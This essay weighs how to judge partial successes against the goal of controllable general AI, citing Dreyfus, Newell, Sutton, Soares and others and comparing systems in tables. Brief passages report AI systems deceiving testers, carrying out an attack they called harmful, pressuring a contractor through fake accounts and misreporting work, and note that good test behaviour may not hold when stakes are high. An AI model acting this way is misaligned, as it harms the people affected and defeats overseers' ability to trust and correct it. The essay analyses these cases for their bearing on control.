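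A smaller version of the idea doesn't need an agreement. The housing association could have a language model write a program that sorts letters, calculates repair deadlines and adds the emergency number where needed. Its staff could review the program and run it without the model. They would know what it does with every letter, but a person or a neural network would still have to interpret unusual complaints.

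## How to judge a partial success against the goal

A program that sorts a housing association's letters can be useful without bringing us closer to a general AI system that people can direct. For sixty years, researchers have argued about when a useful system is also a step towards that goal. Some think early success is weak evidence of how far a method will go. Others point out that the most general systems of 2026 grew out of a narrow tool.

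### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known sceptic, objected in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) to two AI researchers' definition of progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, the first person to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon. Each branch does bring the climber closer to the moon, but climbing better can't take them beyond the top of the tree.

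Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel had seen machine translation researchers solve many easy problems in their first year and conclude that a working system was close.

Slow progress might mean that a method can't reach its goal, or that each gain is harder than the last. Dreyfus thought AI's record suggested the first explanation. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960, the chess program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

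Dreyfus's explanation was that programs succeed when a task has explicit rules and few enough possibilities to check one by one. A human chess player can also notice that a rook is undefended without examining every piece, and only then start working through possible moves. Dreyfus thought digital computers could not notice things this way, and so could not handle everyday language.

Digital's staff expanded XCON from about 250 rules to 6,200, and it became very good at configuring computers. Ten times as many rules about cabinets and cables would still not have made it useful for anything else.

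Large language models do not fit Hubert Dreyfus's argument, because they run on digital computers and handle everyday language. The mathematician Seymour Papert had warned in his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that failing to imagine how a program could do something doesn't show that no program could.

But Dreyfus was right that AI needed a different method. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that recognising patterns might require a computer whose individual components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus mistakenly thought the method would need a new kind of machine, but an ordinary digital computer can run a neural network.

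Someone can therefore use the tree argument only if they say what the method lacks. "XCON cannot learn, so people will have to write every new rule" is a good objection because anyone can check it. Saying "This is only a first step" is not enough, since that applies equally to methods that later succeeded.

### Results that do not add up

*You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether people search their memories one item at a time or all at once. Newell admired the experiments but doubted that thirty more years of them would add up to a theory of the mind. He was writing about experimental psychology, but people sometimes apply his warning to AI.

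One of Newell's examples was about people who hear a different series of sounds in each ear. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to report the sounds in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers trying to explain this, and a new explanation had just appeared in *Science*. Newell was confident that it would not settle the matter either. The same person can do a task by several methods, so a critic can always suggest one that the experimenters hadn't considered.

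He was more hopeful about AI, which he thought had "the ingredients of accumulation". Researchers kept producing new programs that did everything their predecessors did and more. A practical test of progress is therefore whether a new system can do the old one's job in addition to its own.

Mathlib passes easily, because every theorem in the library remains available for the next proof. Language models mostly pass too, since one model can now do work that once needed separate programs for translation, summarising and coding. Expert systems fail, because XCON came after MYCIN but could do none of MYCIN's job. Icecuber, the search program that won a contest on the first ARC puzzles, also fails, because it could solve hardly any of the second set.

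Newell suggested three remedies for psychology. Researchers could build complete models of how people do a task, study every aspect of one complex task, such as chess, or write a single program that can follow the instructions for many different experiments. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), the third idea took up much of his later work. He worked on Soar, a general problem-solving system, until his death in 1992.

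A language model is a single program that takes instructions for many tasks, but it wouldn't have satisfied Newell as a theory, because he wanted to know which method people use. A language model can get an answer right while its users remain unsure how, which also makes it harder to control.

His rule "never average over methods" shows why. Suppose a model scores 90% on questions that closely resemble its training text and 30% on unfamiliar ones. It would score 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. But a user who asks only unfamiliar questions would get 30% accuracy, half what the test led them to expect.

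### Starting with a general system

If combining specialised systems doesn't produce general intelligence, researchers could try to build a general system from the start. The computer scientist Pei Wang of Temple University argued for this approach at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that most work in the field was sound and valuable, but thought it missed AI's original aim of building thinking machines.

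Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. Such a system has limited time and memory, has to accept new tasks at any moment, and learns from its own experience. Specialised programs don't have to work under these conditions. Their designers also mix general principles with tricks that work in only one field, and the two are very hard to separate later.

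Wang would therefore build a general core first and add specialised tools afterwards, because a general system can use specialised tools, as hands use a saw, but combining such tools does not produce a general system. He would judge the core by what it can learn to do rather than by a fixed set of test problems, because a programmer can write a system that solves only those problems.

The first ARC puzzles support Wang's view of testing. By 2020, brute-force search could have solved almost half of them, though it was not much use for other problems. Language models are evidence against his route, but not against his design. Developers trained them on the single task of predicting text and got something like a general core, which can now run code and use other tools.

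Wang's definition also raises a problem for control. He says that work on a problem no longer counts as AI if someone can find the best possible solution. This would exclude Amazon's Zelkova, because access policies are simple enough for a solver to answer questions about them definitively. If intelligence is for situations where nobody knows enough, a general system will often make choices that nobody can prove are safe. Mathematics is an exception because even a proof that takes great intelligence to find can be checked with almost none.

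### Little to show until the last part

A general system might also look like a failure until it is nearly finished. Goertzel has raised this possibility for Hyperon, where perhaps 20 mechanisms would have to work together. Suppose each missing mechanism halves the system's performance. With 10 of the 20 in place, the system would reach about 0.1% of full performance, so a funder who evaluated it then would see almost no results. With 17 it would reach 12.5%, and with 19 it would reach 50%.

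Goertzel's standard for success includes no partial credit. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes his "robot college student test". He will accept that someone has built a general AI when a robot can enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. Wang takes a similar view, pointing out that we can grow a tree but can't produce a leaf alone.

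A missing part can hide a lot of a system's ability. Once OpenAI's memory settings let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning, the model finished an ARC-AGI-3 game that no leading model had been able to finish.

Lenat expected Cyc to change suddenly once enough of the system was in place, but that never happened. Language models became more useful gradually, so a system doesn't have to look hopeless before it becomes general.

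A project with one part missing can have the same low scores as a project that will never work. Supporters of an unfinished system should therefore say which part is missing and which score will rise when they add it. OpenAI's memory settings would have passed such a test within days. Lenat also offered a test of his theory when he put the turning point at 10 million facts, but he moved the target instead of giving up the theory.

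### Building on what works

The most influential argument for following success is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton sees a pattern throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off. Eventually a breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation.

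Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that people should build into AI systems only general methods for discovering things, above all search and learning.

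In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues against relying on handmade knowledge in either neural or symbolic systems. People often read the essay as an argument for neural networks over symbolic AI, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* summarises it roughly that way. But the 1997 chess program was largely symbolic, since it searched through explicit moves, and Sutton says that learning played little part in its success.

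Cyc supports Sutton's argument, but AlphaGeometry supports it only in part. AlphaGeometry's network learned to suggest what to add to a diagram, and its suggestions worked better than hand-written advice, as Sutton would predict. However, the system still used rules of geometry that people had written.

Built-in structure can also save a lot of data. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a hybrid system in which a neural network recognised objects in a scene and a symbolic program answered questions about them, such as whether the rubber object was behind the green one. Mao told Scientific American that a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that the hybrid needed a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the hybrid reached 92%. Sutton could reply that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but the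 benefit could last a long time for a robot that has to learn from real kitchens.

The bigger gap in Sutton's argument is that it covers ability but not control. He wants AI that can discover things as people do, instead of AI that contains what people have already discovered. But a housing association's rule that residents need written consent to keep a dog is a choice the association made, which AI could not discover through search. Somebody has to put such choices into the system, in writing or through training.

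### From a narrow task to many jobs

Language models are the best example of a narrow tool that became general. Speech recognition programs used early language models to choose between phrases that sound alike, such as "four candles" and "fork handles". Larger networks trained on the same basic task of predicting words can now write software and help to prove famous theorems, though few people would have called the early models a step towards general intelligence.

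This is a strong reply to Dreyfus, but it relies on one success chosen in hindsight. Spam filters and chess programs also worked well, but they did not become more general. Predicting text was different because almost any knowledge can help with it. Learning some chemistry helps a network predict chemistry textbooks, but it would not help a chess program play chess. A narrow task is therefore more promising if doing it perfectly would require broad knowledge.

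In a 2005 passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed an "employment test" to measure progress towards broad skill. To pass, AI would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be measured by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. His sample list included receptionist, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. To colleagues who might find this too difficult, he replied that people do all those jobs, so human-level AI must mean being able to do them too.

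Unlike Goertzel's university test, the employment test gives credit for partial success. Its weakness is that a thousand unrelated machines could raise the score without anyone building a general system. XCON would have counted towards the score. Nilsson therefore planned to build general systems that people could teach to do many jobs, instead of automating the jobs one at a time.

The closest current measure is the Remote Labor Index, but it covers only freelance work done on a computer, so it excludes jobs such as dishwashing and roofing.

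Nilsson's word "acceptably" also has to cover how a system does the work. Suppose an assistant completes nine repair requests perfectly and, while working on the tenth, creates fake accounts to pressure a contractor. It might score 100% on a test that counted only finished repairs, but most employers would fire a person who did the same.

### What researchers expected in 2025

In 2025, AAAI asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. Scientific American reports that the vast majority said no, and that most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be needed. The article does not give the exact wording of the questions or say how many people answered.

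The wording matters because some researchers call a language model that writes and runs a program "neural networks alone", while others call it a hybrid. Two AAAI members who expected the same future could therefore have given opposite answers. The members know the field well, but they answered before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and before language models mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games.

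Prominent researchers also disagreed. Sutton told the reporter that adding a more handmade symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Marcus thought the argument was being settled in his favour. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling found the dispute a distraction and said she would do anything that made her robots better. Her approach is sensible for someone who needs a working robot this year, but it doesn't help a funder decide which method will still be improving in ten years.

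### The cases side by side

Four questions make the comparison more concrete. The first two, which concern generality, are whether people have to do new work for each extension and whether the useful part carries over into larger systems. The other two are whether people can still control the system as it takes on more and whether they can depend on its performance.

| System | Fresh human work for each extension? | Carries over into larger systems? | Control survives wider scope? | Dependable? |
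|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN and XCON | Yes, people write new rules | The code that applies the rules can, but the rules cannot | Weakens as rules interact | XCON: 95–98% of orders, after years of correction |
| Cyc | Yes, though each assertion became cheaper | Partly: most of what it used at the Cleveland Clinic was already there | People can trace its answers but can't foresee them all | Unknown, for lack of public tests |
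| Large language models | Less, because training improves many skills at once | Yes, most recent hybrids use one | Not reliably | 96–98% on easy questions, but 86% when they must be consistent |
| AlexNot | Some, for new instructions and pattern matchers | Probably, as a partner for a neural system | Untested outside small problems | 13% of public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
| Networks with Lean | Little for proofs, but people must check new statements | Yes, Lean can check a proof from any source | Yes for valid logic, no for what the statement means | Very, once Lean accepts a proof |
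| Zelkova | Yes, people choose each limit | The solvers do | Only where people can state the rules exactly | Very, though it sometimes returns "unknown" |
| The flower recogniser in small parts | Yes, people name and sort the parts | One part was easy to replace | Untested at scale | 76%, against 92% for an ordinary network |

No system does well on all four questions. Language models are strongest on the first two and weak on control. Zelkova is strong on control because its guarantees are firm, but weak on the first two because people have to write down every limit.

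Neural networks combined with Lean come closest to the goal because the network provides the ability and Lean separately provides the control. Claude could become ten times better at finding proofs without making Lean any less strict. In XCON, the same rules provided both ability and control, so every new ability made the program harder to control.

The table can't show how much each weakness matters. A low score may improve within months, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. But people will still need to choose the limits however good the technology becomes, and those who want control should want to keep that choice.

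### If ability comes before understanding

The order in which these parts arrive may matter as much as the parts themselves. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that AI's abilities were likely to grow faster than people's understanding of it. Researchers need to know how an AI system works to aim it at the right goals. But the same knowledge shows them where the system is wasteful or muddled, and fixing those faults makes it more capable. Soares expected the gains in ability to come first, so that control would always lag behind.

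He also thought that people would struggle to tell real solutions from false ones. A model that answers moral questions well may only be good at predicting what people want to hear. Claude Mythos 5 is evidence for his view, since it could describe an attack as harmful and still carry it out.

Soares's third concern was that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how an AI system will behave the first time the stakes are high. The system may behave well in tests because it has no real chance to do otherwise. Similarly, if a country tries out a future dictator by letting him run a town where the residents can still throw him out, his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he will do with an army. Soares concluded that the world should stop building more capable AI and look for another route.

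Other researchers reply that people can study control only on systems capable enough to need it. Betley and colleagues could not have discovered emergent misalignment in XCON, because they needed a model general enough that training it on insecure code would also change its answers about human beings. Critics also deny that powerful systems are always hard to control. For example, a program can beat every human player at Go without doing anything to prevent people from switching it off.

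Both arguments allow a middle course. The Wright brothers learned to steer gliders before they added an engine. To learn steering, they needed a machine that flew, but it didn't have to be powerful. By the same reasoning, researchers should study each fault in the weakest model that has it, and developers should wait for a remedy before building a much stronger model.

Commercial AI hasn't followed that order. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when tests revealed deception, but it had already built the model. ARIA gave up its plan for a gatekeeper before anyone could try it on a real power grid, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly. Soares's forecast that ability would come first has held up well. His conclusion that everyone should stop is harder to judge, because researchers learned much of what they now know about these faults from models he would not have built.

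### Putting numbers on a project

A funder can combine these considerations in a simple formula. Let U be a project's immediate usefulness, p the chance that it makes the difference in reaching a general system people can control, and V the value of reaching it. The project is worth

U + p × V.

Dreyfus's objection is that enthusiasts overestimate p. Soares's argument implies that p can be negative, if a project adds ability faster than control.

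The right p also depends on how much time is left. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

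Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from the same month. They also expect AI to improve quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the pace of change in people and organisations will determine when AI's effects arrive. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a machine can check and its performance on open-ended tasks. They want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient.

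Suppose a funder must choose among three projects, and V is 10,000 points. The numbers here are invented, and neither group has endorsed them.

- An assistant that answers tenants' letters is worth 10 points a year until something replaces it, and does nothing for the larger goal. On the fast view it lasts one year, and on the slow view six.
- A set of tests for catching AI agents that misreport their work has an immediate use of 5 points. If it is ready in time, it has a 0.5% chance of making the difference. The chance that it is ready in time is 60% on the fast view and 90% on the slow one.
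- A readable general system has no immediate use, but has a 1% chance of making the difference if it is ready in time. The chance of that is 5% on the fast view and 70% on the slow one.

| Project | Worth on the fast view | Worth on the slow view |
|---|---|---|
| Letter assistant | 10 + 0 = 10 | 60 + 0 = 60 |
| Honesty tests | 5 + (0.3% × 10,000) = 35 | 5 + (0.45% × 10,000) = 50 |
| Readable general system | 0 + (0.05% × 10,000) = 5 | 0 + (0.7% × 10,000) = 70 |

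On the fast view, the honesty tests come first and the readable system last, because the system would almost certainly arrive too late. The slow view reverses this order completely. A funder who can't decide between the two forecasts might still choose the tests, since their value changes least.

Small changes in the estimates can change these results. If the readable system's 1% chance were really 0.5%, it would fall from 70 points to 35 on the slow view, and from first place to last. If Soares is right and the letter assistant does slight harm by speeding up AI, with a p of −0.2%, it would lose 20 points and become worse than nothing on the fast view.

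A very large V causes a different problem. If the goal is worth a billion points, a one-in-ten-million chance of reaching it adds 100 points, more than anything in the table. The tree-climber could always use this to justify climbing one more branch. Dreyfus warned in 1965 that people could always defend research that had enjoyed an early success.

The best protection is to base p on evidence. Before the money is spent, a project's leaders can name a result they expect by a certain date, one that would be surprising if their method were a dead end. If the date passes without the result, the funder should lower p, even if the system has gained paying customers, which are a reason to raise U.
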